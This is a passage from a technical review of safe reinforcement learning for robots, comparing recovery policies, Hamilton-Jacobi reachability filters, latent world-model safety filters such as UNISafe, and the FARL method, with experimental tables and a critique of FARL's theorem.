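Here γ is the task's discount factor, 0.99 in these experiments, and r_end is the reward on the final step. The robot earns no other reward during recovery, so a long recovery reduces the value more than a short one. On Go1, a simulated four-legged robot, recoveries lasted about 20 steps on average. Since 0.99^20 is about 0.82, leaving the safe region there reduces the robot's value on its return by about 18%. On Ant, a less stable robot, the average was 159 steps, which leaves about a fifth of that value. Unlike Yang and colleagues, the designer does not need to choose a separate penalty for overrides. With random physics, the formula gives a single noisy sample of the true value.

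The masked gradient also leaves a gap. Because it skips every step outside the safe region, it teaches the task policy nothing about how to act there. SafeExplorer therefore adds an imitation term, which raises the probability of the recovery policy's actions in those states:

L = −(λ / N) × Σ_outside σ × log π_θ(a_rec | s_t)

Training lowers L while also optimizing PPO's usual objective. N is the number of recovery steps in the batch, and λ, set at 0.001, keeps L's influence small. The switch σ is 1 if the recovery returned the robot to the safe region and 0 if it ended in a fall. Without σ, the robot would also learn to copy failed recoveries. Replacing this switch with a weight based on the change in estimated value gave worse results.

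### Results on three simulated robots

Daneshmand and colleagues tested the four-legged Ant, a model of the commercial Unitree Go1, and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner confined to a vertical plane. They trained a recovery policy for each robot in advance. The safe region started small and grew steadily, so the recovery policy intervened often at first and less often as the task policy improved.

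They also ported the two earlier methods to PPO, with the same recovery policies and safe region. Both ports store the proposed action, and the Yang port also subtracts 1 from the reward. Neither port keeps the original rule for when to switch, and the Recovery RL port also drops off-policy learning. The experiment therefore compares ways of handling overridden steps rather than the complete published systems. It also includes two single-policy methods designed to keep falls within a limit, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and a Lagrangian version of PPO. The table gives average falls during training over ten seeds.

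| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no safeguard | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Recovery RL port | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| Yang port | 1,135 | 55,202 | 5,410 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

The three robots fell 255, 43 and 21 times less often with SafeExplorer than with plain PPO, and earned similar or higher reward. Go1 still fell about once every three minutes of simulated time, compared with once every nine seconds with PPO. The training would have taken about 44 hours on a real robot, far more than the 102 minutes of practice on the A1. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore present the method as an improvement to PPO rather than a practical way to train on hardware.

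The ports reduced falls on HalfCheetah and Go1 but led to more falls than plain PPO on Ant, where tuning did not fix either one. The recovery policy failed in 8.7% of its interventions on Ant, compared with 0.2% on HalfCheetah and about 3% on Go1. The task policies kept relying on a recovery policy that often failed, and never learned to avoid unsafe states themselves.

Selective imitation accounted for most of the reduction in falls on Ant. The robot fell about 50,000 times with the masked gradient alone and about 35,000 times with the value formula added. Adding imitation of successful recoveries cut the falls to 866. A version with masking and imitation but an ordinary value network did just as well, with 662 falls on Ant and 626 on Go1. But when the team removed the mask from that version, so that the executed recovery actions entered PPO's gradient, training collapsed and Go1 fell more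 than 100,000 times.

Growing the safe region was also important, at least on HalfCheetah, where every fixed size tested led to 1,400 falls or more. On Go1, a fixed region of half the maximum size led to fewer falls (390) than the growing one, with about the same reward.

The two single-policy methods, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, fell about as rarely as SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah, and CPO did so on Ant as well. Both earned lower rewards than SafeExplorer. On HalfCheetah they scored about 2,750 against 3,855, and on Ant CPO scored 1,153 and PPO-Lagrangian 1,530 against 2,698. On Go1 both exceeded their fall budget many times over. A recovery policy therefore clearly improved safety only on Go1, the hardest of the three robots, although it allowed better performance on all of them.

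In separate runs, the team switched the recovery policy off after training. HalfCheetah and Ant kept their full return. Go1 lost 11% of its return and fell in about two of every five ten-second episodes, so its recovery policy has to stay on during deployment.

### What a recovery policy costs

These counts leave out the falls that occurred while the recovery policy was being trained. Daneshmand and colleagues started each of its training episodes from a random, often unstable posture. Training the recovery policies they used took 168 falls on HalfCheetah, 17,723 on Ant and 5,469 on Go1. Adding these falls to SafeExplorer's total sharply reduces its advantage over PPO.

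| What the fall count includes | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task training only | 255× fewer | 43× fewer | 21× fewer |
| Task training and recovery training | 21.3× fewer | 2.0× fewer | 2.8× fewer |
| The same, with one recovery policy shared by 40 runs | 200× fewer | 29× fewer | 18× fewer |

The single-policy methods also look better when falls are counted as in the second row. CPO, which needs no recovery policy, fell 838 times on Ant, while SafeExplorer and its recovery policy together fell about 18,600 times. On HalfCheetah, the totals were 17 and about 183. SafeExplorer keeps the lowest total only on Go1, with about 6,300 falls.

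These extra falls do little harm if the recovery policy practises in simulation or in a rig that catches the robot. A laboratory that trains many skills on the same robot can also reuse the policy. The controller on the A1 came from simulation, so the robot did not have to fall to learn how to recover. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* tests a method called SOOPER on real hardware, and SOOPER also takes its fallback policy from a simulator or from recorded data. The paper proves that SOOPER stays safe throughout learning if the fallback is cautious, even if it is not good at the task.

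A recovery policy trained in simulation still has to work on the real robot, and a bad one can do serious damage. To measure the effect of a bad policy, Daneshmand and colleagues compared three recovery policies on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker that falls quickly once it loses balance. They collected 200 states from which the robot would almost always fall without help, and measured how often each policy prevented the fall. They then trained the task policy with each recovery policy, keeping everything else the same.

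| Recovery policy | Falls during training | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Saves the robot 97% of the time | 9,634 | 636 |
| None (plain PPO) | 37,954 | 848 |
| Saves the robot 72% of the time | 120,080 | 29 |
| Saves the robot 58% of the time | 115,608 | 30 |

The best recovery policy cut falls to about a quarter of the number without one, but also reduced the reward by 25%. With the other two, the robot fell roughly three times as often as with no recovery policy and learned almost nothing. A 72% success rate is too low with a strict trigger, because the recovery policy takes over again and again, often when the task policy might have kept its balance anyway. If each takeover were an independent trial, a policy that succeeds 97% of the time would last about 33 takeovers before a fall, and one that succeeds 72% of the time would last fewer than four.

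The trigger also has to suit the robot. When it used the team's original measure of distance from upright, even the 97% policy barely improved on PPO, leaving at least 33,000 falls. In runs with that measure, 61% of falls came in episodes where the recovery policy never took over, because the walker could collapse straight downwards without setting off the trigger. The team advises testing a recovery policy on states like the 200 from Walker2D before any task training. A recovery policy's reward during its own training did not predict how well it would protect the robot.

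## Safety filters that look for a way out

The learned critics described so far estimate how likely the robot is to fail if it keeps following its current policies. Engineers can instead use a method from control theory called *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* to compute whether any sequence of actions would still avoid failure. The robot can keep working on its task as long as such a sequence exists, so overrides come later and the recovery policy has less room for error.

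### The best the robot can still do

The calculation starts from a *margin* ℓ(s), a number that is positive in safe states and negative in failed ones. For a cart rolling towards a wall, the margin could be the distance in metres to a line just in front of the wall. The *safety value* V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will meet from state s onwards if it acts as well as possible. A negative value means that failure is now unavoidable. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, write the rule for computing it as:

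V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max_a V(s′)}

Here s′ is the state that action a leads to. The maximum picks the best action, and the minimum keeps the worst moment of the run, so safe behaviour later cannot make up for a crash.

Suppose each second the cart either keeps its speed or slows by 1 m/s, then rolls for one second at the resulting speed. If it brakes fully from 3 m/s, it rolls 2 m, then 1 m, then stops, so it needs 3 m to stop. The table compares this value with the risk score from a critic trained only on carts that ran into the wall. The discount of 0.9 and threshold of 0.3 are from the earlier worked example.

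| Distance to the line at 3 m/s | Risk score for keeping speed | Safety value one second later |
|---|---|---|
| 34 m | 0.28 | 28 |
| 31 m | 0.31 (override) | 25 |
| 7 m | 0.73 | 1 |
| 4 m | 0.81 | −2 (override) |

The risk critic stops the cart 31 m from the line, while the reachability critic lets it roll until it is 4 m away. A risk critic trained alongside a good recovery policy would also wait longer before stopping the cart, but it would still evaluate that policy rather than the best possible one.

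The same calculation produces the recovery policy. At 4 m, keeping speed leads to a state with value −2, and braking leads to one with value 1. The larger value determines V, and the recovery policy takes the action that leads to it, which is braking. This method doesn't need the human demonstrations of recovery that Shithil and Liu used.

The cart stops with 1 m to spare. If the floor were wet and the brakes half as strong, it would cross the line. Designers therefore usually override the task policy when V falls to a small positive threshold instead of zero. The override is also abrupt. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes an alternative, taken from earlier work, in which the filter gently steers the task policy's action as danger approaches.

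### Discounting without losing the answer

For small problems, a computer can solve the equation exactly on a grid of states. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, note that the cost of such methods grows steeply with the number of state variables, and they turn to reinforcement learning for larger problems. Repeated updates with the plain equation need not settle on one answer, so they add a discount factor γ:

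V(s) = (1 − γ) × ℓ(s) + γ × min{ℓ(s), max_a V(s′)}

The first term is the current margin multiplied by a small weight, and the second is the original rule multiplied by a large one. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step. When γ is below 1, the equation has a single solution, which approaches the exact safety value as γ approaches 1.

A low γ can make a robot look safe when it can no longer avoid a crash. For example, a cart moving at 5 m/s needs 10 m to stop, so if it is 9 m from the line, its exact value is −1. With γ = 0.9, the formula gives +0.86, because the large current margin outweighs a crash several steps away. With γ = 0.9999, it gives −0.998.

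### A fast robot dog with a learned escape

Before these filters were used on robot arms, *Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a related value on a four-legged robot, a Unitree Go1 trained to run between obstacles at up to 3.1 m/s. This *reach-avoid value* estimates whether the running policy will reach its goal without a collision. It evaluates only that policy, without taking a maximum over actions, so it belongs with the critics that predict what happens if the robot keeps following its current policy.

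The value also guides the recovery. When it indicates danger, a program searches for forward, sideways and turning speeds that bring the robot closer to its goal while returning the value to the safe range. The recovery policy, which has learned to follow speed commands quickly, then moves the robot at those speeds.

In crowded simulated courses, the safeguard cut collisions from 21.7% of runs to 5.7%. The success rate hardly changed (77.3% without it and 79.1% with it), but runs that ended at the time limit rose from 1.0% to 15.2%. Most of the prevented collisions therefore became unfinished runs. Graded labels also helped. When He and colleagues marked only the moment of collision, instead of raising the failure signal over the ten preceding steps, the collision rate was 14.7%.

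The real robot succeeded in 9 or 10 out of 10 runs at each of three test sites. It collided once in a dim corridor, where its vision network missed an object. The value function was trained on stationary obstacles, so an object moving faster than the robot can retreat may still hit it.

### Reachability inside a world model

A margin can easily be computed from the distance to an obstacle, but no simple formula describes how close a bag of sweets is to spilling. Nakamura and colleagues' *latent safety filter* learns both the margin and the physics from recordings. Its world model has two parts. An encoder compresses camera images and joint readings into a list of numbers, the *latent state* z, and a transition model predicts the next latent state from z and an action. Li and colleagues' Failure-Aware RL also uses a world model to predict failures.

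A failure classifier supplies the margin. People or a simulator label recorded images as safe or failed, and the classifier learns to output positive values for safe images and negative values for failed ones. It detects only failures that are already visible. In a simulated recording of an arm knocking over two blocks, it detected failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, while the safety value had turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

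The critic and the recovery policy then train without moving the robot. A program encodes a random recorded observation, lets the recovery policy try actions, and uses the world model to predict the results. In a test with a simulated car, these imagined runs were limited to 25 steps because longer ones could drift into states unlike any in the recordings. When the robot is working, the filter predicts the state one step after the proposed action and overrides the action if that state's value is too low.

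In the car test, the image-based recovery policy kept the car safe in 240 of 250 trials that started where escape was possible, compared with 246 for a policy trained on the car's true position and physics.

In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. The competing filter used the risk critic from SQRL with the same world model and failure classifier. That critic scored a policy trained to minimise risk, so both filters assumed careful behaviour after the proposed action. The comparison is therefore more about whether to measure accumulated risk or the worst margin than about whether to assume the robot carries on or tries to escape. Each row of the table covers 50 runs.

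| Filter | Success | Block toppled | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter toppled blocks in 10 runs and the stricter risk critic in 11, so they differed more clearly in how much they let the arm do. Tightening the critic's risk threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 nearly stopped the arm from finishing. Nakamura and colleagues report only one threshold for their own filter here, so its sensitivity to that setting is untested in this task.

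### Keeping the sweets in the bag

In the hardware test, a Franka arm had to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The world model learned from 1,000 recordings of random movement, 150 of successful lifts and 150 of spills. The team labelled the spills by hand.

They also trained a deliberately bad task policy. It copied people lifting the bag by its closed end, which was harmless during the demonstrations because the team had sealed the opening. When the bag was open, this policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs. The filter reduced that to 4 of 15, and in three of those four only one Skittle fell out. A good task policy spilled a single Skittle in one of 15 runs, both with and without the filter.

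The same filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the M&Ms bags as similar objects, while the transition model still predicted that they would move like Skittles bags.

### Treating the unknown as a failure

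A world model can be most misleading in situations missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a world model trained on recordings in which a simulated car never enters an obstacle. The model predicted that a car driving into the obstacle would jump to a safe position on the other side. A recovery policy trained on such predictions can learn to steer towards the obstacle.

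Their filter, UNISafe, treats poorly known transitions as failures. Several small networks, five for the robot arm, each predict the next latent state as a bell curve. The filter measures their disagreement as:

u = H(average of the curves) − average of H(each curve)

The entropy H measures how spread out a distribution is. If all five networks predict the same wide curve, the outcome is random but the situation is familiar, and u is zero. If they predict narrow curves in different places, their average is much more spread out than each curve, and u is large. Shithil and Liu estimate uncertainty in a single pass, without the extra networks.

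The margin then becomes

min{ℓ(z), κ × (ε − u)}

where ε is the highest acceptable disagreement and κ is a positive scaling factor. Once u exceeds ε, the margin is negative, exactly as if an object had fallen. Because the safety value looks ahead, the recovery policy also learns to turn back before it reaches unfamiliar states.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε by *conformal prediction*, which uses held-out recordings to choose a threshold with a known error rate. For each of 30 recordings of a task with a Jenga tower, they found the level that 90% of the disagreement scores stayed below. They set ε to the 28th smallest of these levels. A new recording from the same source then has at least a 90% chance of keeping 90% of its steps under the threshold. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar ones the filter will catch.

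A simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Of the two task policies, one had learned by trial and error and the other by imitating demonstrations.

| Task policy | Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Trial and error | Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
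| Trial and error | UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Imitation | None | 52% | 44% | 4% |
| Imitation | Latent safety filter | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| Imitation | UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% |

The imitation policy failed more often with the original filter than with no filter. UNISafe cut failures to about a third, but more than a quarter of its runs never finished. Better data can make the extra caution unnecessary. In the car task, both filters were equally accurate at predicting safety once the training set included 500 random recordings as well as 1,000 expert ones.

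In the hardware test, a Franka arm had to take a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The training data contained 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 random movements that touched nothing. Seo and colleagues then replayed 50 recordings that had ended in a collapse, letting each filter override the recorded actions. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the original filter and 8% with UNISafe, although the original filter had the stricter value threshold. UNISafe overrode 19% of the actions, while the original filter overrode 8%. All the replays were of attempts that had ended in a collapse, so these figures do not show how often UNISafe would interrupt successful attempts.

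The team also added a stopping rule. If even the recovery policy's action leads to high disagreement, the robot halts and waits for a person. The robot continued when the target block changed colour, but halted when the scene looked very different from the training images.

### When the model is confidently wrong

Even an exact solution of the safety equation would apply only to the world model. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their working system has no formal assurances, because the world model, the classifier and the learned value all contain errors. UNISafe addresses one source of error, but networks trained on the same recordings can all make the same mistake.

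*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tests UNISafe on a simulated car that speeds up by half on a slippery patch, which the training recordings did not include. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the car crashed. In a simulated arm task with altered timing, UNISafe instead flagged so many states as unfamiliar that the robot often stalled.

At every step, their alternative filter compares the predicted latent state with the one the encoder produces from the new image. Recent prediction errors set the radius of a region around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value it can find in that region. A run of errors therefore makes the filter more cautious by enlarging the region.

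Cao and Bansal tested this in 480 runs with a real robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the recorded action jerked the tomato out, their filter and UNISafe rescued many of the failing attempts, while the original latent filter rescued few. When the camera images arrived two-thirds of a second late, their filter made twice as many rescues as the best competing filter.

The proven limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius is loose. With the settings used on hardware, it guarantees with 75% probability that this happens in no more than 45% of steps, plus an allowance that shrinks as the run gets longer. It also doesn't limit how often the robot drops tomatoes.

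The encoder can also cause failures by discarding information. If a safe and an unsafe situation produce the same latent state, no filter that reads only that state can distinguish them. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, group similar latent states and actions and measure the share of safe examples that fall in a group with an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per group must refuse at least that share of safe examples to block every recorded hazard. In a visual navigation task, this share was lowest for a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. The filter using that encoder also refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

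Mootz and colleagues also show how to limit the chance of accepting a hazardous action to a chosen level δ with any encoder. The calibration needs at least 1/δ − 1 recorded hazards, or 19 for a 5% limit and 99 for a 1% limit. The limit applies to each hazardous proposal separately, so the chance of accepting at least one grows with the number of proposals. If the errors were independent, a robot with a 5% limit could have a 64% chance of accepting at least one of 20 hazards.

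The result also assumes that new hazards resemble the calibration hazards. That is plausible for a finished policy doing a fixed task, and the arm experiments in this section all guarded finished policies, recordings or human operators. If the robot is still learning, distribution shift can break the assumption. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a good estimate of the safety value takes many samples, but a robot that must stay safe while learning can make only a limited number of attempts.

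## How FARL predicts and avoids failures

Failure-Aware Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning (FARL), which Li and colleagues released in January 2026, protects a robot arm while it is still learning, whereas the latent safety filters protected arms whose policies were already finished. Both use a world model to look ahead, but FARL uses it to predict what the task policy is about to do rather than to search for actions that avoid failure.

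### From demonstrations to practice

The arm starts with a task policy trained on demonstrations. Li and colleagues argue that imitation alone often overfits to the demonstrated situations, so the policy also needs practice on the robot. *Uni-O4* (Lei, He and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a four-legged robot on a latex mattress. After training on 180,000 recorded steps, the robot could run slowly but crashed at high speed. After another 100,000 steps of practice, it reached 1.62 m/s.

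Exploration during this practice still causes intervention-requiring failures, so FARL adds a safety critic and a recovery policy, and trains both before practice begins.

The offline phase uses three kinds of recording.

| Recordings | What happens in them | What learns from them |
|---|---|---|
| Task demonstrations | The robot completes the job | Task policy and world model |
| Recovery demonstrations | The robot avoids or escapes a near-failure | Recovery policy |
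| Failure demonstrations | The robot goes on to fail | World model |

Li and colleagues collect all three kinds of data on the real arm by having a person steer it by remote control. To record a recovery, the operator waits until the robot is approaching a failure and then corrects its motion. To record a failure, the operator guides the robot into one it would probably meet when acting alone. Each kind takes 10 to 20 minutes to record, so a new task requires 30 to 60 minutes of human work.

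In simulation, the team used 20 medium-quality task demonstrations per task and 120 recoveries from a hand-written script. To collect failures, they added random noise to the pretrained task policy and kept the runs that failed, which gave 20,000 to 200,000 steps per task. These failures should resemble those that occur during exploration, because they come from the same policy with similar randomness. On the real arm, an operator has to guess which failures exploration will cause.

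### Training the two policies

FARL trains both policies with Uni-O4, whose first author, Kun Lei, is also a lead author of FARL. Many methods for learning from recordings penalize the policy for departing from the recorded actions. Lei and colleagues say these penalties can make later practice unstable or limit how far the policy improves. Uni-O4 instead uses the same PPO update on the recordings and on the robot.

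Training begins with *behaviour cloning*, in which a network learns to reproduce the recorded actions. Lei and colleagues train four policies this way and give each a small bonus for differing from the others, because the recordings may contain several ways of doing the task.

PPO then improves the policies without moving the robot. It needs the *advantage* of each action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

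Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the average over the actions the policy would take there. Both concern the task reward, not the risk of failure. A positive advantage means that the action is better than the policy's average. PPO maximises

J = E[ min{ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − η, 1 + η) × A} ], with ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

The ratio ρ measures how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to take the action. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − η and 1 + η. With η = 0.2, the value in Daneshmand and colleagues' experiments, raising a good action's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain. This keeps each round of improvement small, which matters when the advantages come from old recordings and may be wrong for unfamiliar actions.

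After a number of updates, Uni-O4, by Lei and colleagues, checks whether the new policy is better before building on it. It estimates this from the recordings instead of running a trial on the robot. A learned dynamics model simulates both policies for a fixed number of steps, and the program adds up the Q values along the way. The new policy replaces the old one only if its total is higher. In simulated walking tasks, this check agreed with the results of running the policies in the simulator about 80% of the time.

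The best of the policies is then trained further on the robot with ordinary PPO. FARL does this only for the task policy. It trains the recovery policy with behaviour cloning and the offline updates, then keeps it fixed.

### A world model that predicts failure

FARL's world model closely resembles *TD-MPC2* (2023), a method for learning a compact model of a task and planning with it. *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (2025) lists the five parts of TD-MPC2. Two of them, the encoder h and the transition model d, do the same jobs as in the latent safety filters. The other three predict the reward, the value and a good action. Li and colleagues' model has two more:

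- a failure output C(z, a), which predicts the binary signal c for taking action a in latent state z;
- a decoder S(z), which turns a latent state back into an observation.

Training compares five predictions with the recordings.

| Loss term | Prediction | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | R(z_i, a_i) | The recorded reward r_i |
| Value | Q(z_i, a_i) | r_i + γ × Q⁻(z_i+1, π(z_i+1)) |
| Consistency | d(z_i, a_i) | h⁻(s_i+1), the encoding of the next observation |
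| Failure | C(z_i, a_i) | The failure label c_i |
| Decoder | S(z_i) | The observation s_i |

The superscript minus conventionally marks a slowly updated copy of a network, which stops the target from shifting with every update. Here π is the world model's own action predictor, not the task policy. The total loss over a stretch of recording is

Σ_i λ^(i−t) × (w₁ L_reward + w₂ L_value + w₃ L_consistency + w₄ L_failure + w₅ L_decoder)

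The sum runs from step t to step t + H. The weights w₁ to w₅ balance the five terms, and λ makes errors at later steps count for less.

The failure and decoder terms are squared errors. The value term is a cross-entropy, a measure of error for predicted probabilities. FARL's full paper gives a squared error for the reward term and a cross-entropy for the consistency term, but a shorter version for a workshop at ICRA, a robotics conference, gives the reverse. The workshop version matches TD-MPC2, so it is probably correct.

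Li and colleagues train the model to predict reward and value, although the override rule uses neither, because these predictions enrich the latent state and keep the model from overfitting to patterns in the failure labels. A network trained only on failure labels from a few dozen recordings of broken glasses might associate failure with a coincidental detail, such as the arm's starting position. To predict reward as well, it has to represent where the glass is and where it should go.

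The decoder converts each predicted latent state into an observation, because the task policy takes observations, not latent states, as input. The policy can then compute the next action. TD-MPC2 has no decoder, and *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* notes that reconstructing detailed observations takes a lot of computation and is often unnecessary. Reconstruction should take little computation in FARL, because a separate vision program reduces the camera images to the positions of a few objects.

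FARL's world model also doesn't need retraining when the task policy changes, because it stores only how the objects move and what failure looks like. If the task policy learns to push more gently, the next forecast uses the gentler pushes. Recovery RL's critic has to keep learning as the task policy changes, because it estimates the risk of continuing with particular policies.

### Looking a few steps ahead

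When the task policy proposes an action during practice, the world model first predicts whether that action causes a failure and what latent state follows. The decoder turns that latent state into an observation, the task policy chooses its next action from it, and the cycle repeats. The risk is the discounted sum of the predicted failures:

C_H = Σ_i γ_risk^(i−t) × C(z_i, a_i), for i from t to t + H

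The recovery policy acts if C_H exceeds the risk threshold.

In this example with invented numbers, H is 4, γ_risk is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.3. The glass is 12 cm from the table's edge, and the task policy proposes a quick push towards the mark.

| Steps ahead | Distance to the edge | Predicted failure | Discount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 cm | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 9 cm | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.000 |
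| 2 | 6 cm | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.041 |
| 3 | 4 cm | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.146 |
| 4 | 3 cm | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.197 |

The sum is about 0.38, so the recovery policy takes over and pulls the glass back, even though the proposed push itself is harmless. With H = 3, the sum would be 0.19 and the robot would carry out the push.

H limits the warning time, because a failure more than H steps away adds nothing to the sum, even if it is certain. At the real arm's rate of about five actions a second, four steps take about 0.8 seconds. Li and colleagues found that a short look-ahead was enough for their manipulation tasks. A short look-ahead also limits how far the model's errors can build up, since each prediction starts from the one before.

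Unlike Recovery RL's risk value, the sum also has no factor (1 − c), so it keeps counting after the first failure. Suppose the model predicts that the glass will certainly fall at step 3 and still be on the floor at step 4, and it has learned to label both steps as failures. C_H is then 0.73 + 0.66, or about 1.39, while Recovery RL's formula gives 0.73. Li and colleagues describe C_H as a discounted probability, but it can exceed 1, and a threshold that suits one critic may not suit the other.

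The mix of recordings also affects the scale of the critic's predictions. A network that minimises squared error on labels of 0 and 1 learns to predict the share of failures among similar training examples. If an operator has deliberately pushed many glasses off the table, that share will be higher than in ordinary operation, and the critic will tend to raise too many alarms unless the threshold allows for this.

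FARL's forecast assumes that the task policy stays in control for all H steps. Recovery RL's critic accounts for later overrides by the recovery policy, and the reachability filters assume that the robot will take the best possible actions to avoid failure. FARL will therefore tend to intervene earlier than either when the recovery policy is good. FARL executes the recovery policy's action without checking it first, whereas UNISafe halts the robot when even the recovery action leads to an unfamiliar state.

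### Why both safety parts stay frozen

FARL updates only the task policy during practice. Li and colleagues keep the recovery policy fixed because they have little failure data, and they observed that this made exploration on the real robot safer. Updating it on a few new near-failures could degrade what it learned from the demonstrations, and this would become apparent only the next time the robot needed to recover. They also freeze the world model to keep failures rare.

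Freezing the safety critic and recovery policy also did far less harm in Recovery RL's block task than skipping their pretraining. Freezing makes the system easier to test too, because an engineer can check both parts before practice and know they won't change.

The drawback is that FARL does not update its world model, safety critic or recovery policy after a failure. If the world model fails to predict that a movement will topple the glass, it will fail again the next time the arm makes that movement. Each failure the critic misses is an example of what the training data lacked, but FARL does not use it to correct the model.

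Distribution shift makes this worse over time. The failure recordings cover failures that the pretrained policy was likely to have. As the task policy improves, it may push faster or approach the mark from another side, where the world model has seen few examples. The forecast is based on the new policy's actions but may mispredict their effects. FARL has no counterpart to UNISafe's disagreement score, which would flag such a prediction as unreliable. A compromise would be to keep the safety parts fixed during a session and retrain them between sessions on the failures that occurred.

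### The "action correction" theorem

Overrides interrupt the task, so they might be expected to slow learning. Li and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why FARL can improve both safety and performance. It classifies an action as risky if its C_H is above the threshold and as safe otherwise. The probability that the task policy chooses a risky action in state s is p_risk(s). The theorem makes three assumptions:

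1. The task policy sometimes proposes risky actions, so the average of p_risk(s) is above zero.
2. In every state, the recovery policy chooses a safe action with probability at least 1 − ε_rec.
3. Safe actions have a higher average advantage than risky ones, by at least δ, where δ is positive.

From these, Li and colleagues derive

ΔJ_FARL ≥ ΔJ_baseline + E[p_risk(s)] × δ × (1 − ε_rec) − O(ε_rec)

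ΔJ is the policy improvement over the same training without overrides. It grows with how often the task policy proposes risky actions, how much worse those actions are than safe ones, and how reliable the recovery policy is. The last term is a loss, roughly proportional to ε_rec, from cases where the recovery policy's own action is unsafe.

The proof sketch compares average advantages with and without overrides. In an invented example, the task policy in one state makes a safe push 80% of the time, with advantage +1, and a risky push 20% of the time, with advantage −4. The recovery policy always makes a safe retreat, with advantage −1. Without overrides, the average advantage is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0. With overrides, the retreat replaces the risky push, and the average rises to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

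### Better actions, but not necessarily better learning

The baseline improvement is zero in this example because the proof sketch defines it as the average advantage of the task policy's own actions. Advantage measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average, so it always averages to zero over the policy's own actions. Daneshmand and colleagues use the same fact in one of their proofs. Taken literally, ΔJ_baseline = 0 would mean that PPO without overrides never improves a policy, but the unprotected policies in Li and colleagues' own experiments did improve with practice.

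Under the theorem's assumptions, the robot executes better actions on average with the override on than it would with the same task policy alone. The proof does not include PPO updates, so it does not show that training with overrides makes the next version of the task policy better than it would have been without them.

The claim about executed actions also needs a correction before it can support a claim about return. According to the performance difference lemma, a standard result that Daneshmand and colleagues also use, the protected robot's return exceeds that of the task policy alone by the average advantage of its executed actions, divided by 1 − γ. This average must be taken over the states that the protected robot visits, but Li and colleagues take it over the states that the unprotected policy visits. The two averages can differ considerably, because a robot that keeps retreating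 from the edge spends its time in different places.

The theorem depends most on the third assumption, which the two versions of the paper word differently. The full paper assumes that safe actions in general are better than risky ones by δ, which is not enough for the proof. In the example, the task policy's safe push is better than its risky push by 5, so δ could be 5 and the theorem would guarantee a gain of 0.2 × 5 = 1. The actual gain is 0.6, because after an override the robot makes the recovery policy's retreat, which is worse for the task than the safe push.

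In the workshop version, Li and colleagues require the recovery policy's safe actions to be better than the task policy's risky ones by δ. Here that difference is 3, and the predicted gain of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 is correct. The new wording fixes the argument, but the assumption is now very close to the conclusion. If the replacements are better by δ on average, replacing a fifth of the actions gains a fifth of δ.

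Whether the assumption holds depends on the task and its reward. Suppose the robot earns 100 points for reaching the mark and 0 for breaking the glass. A quick push succeeds 90% of the time and breaks the glass otherwise, for an average of 90 points. A retreat avoids the breakage but takes so much time that the robot reaches the mark in only 80% of attempts, for an average of 80 points. Overriding the push with a retreat therefore lowers the expected return by 10 points. An engineer may still want the override, because breaking a glass is worse than the reward reflects. The theorem assumes that this conflict doesn't occur, although the conflict is the main reason for having a separate safety critic.

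The assumption is more plausible when a failure ends the episode early and loses a lot of reward, or when the recovery is brief. For example, if knocking the glass over makes the task impossible, avoiding it improves both safety and task performance.

The second assumption is also demanding because it covers every state, including those where the glass is already toppling and no action can save it. Whether an action counts as safe also depends on what the task policy will do next, so a sensible retreat can be judged unsafe. For example, the arm may draw the glass back 2 cm, but the forecast then shows the task policy pushing it over the edge.

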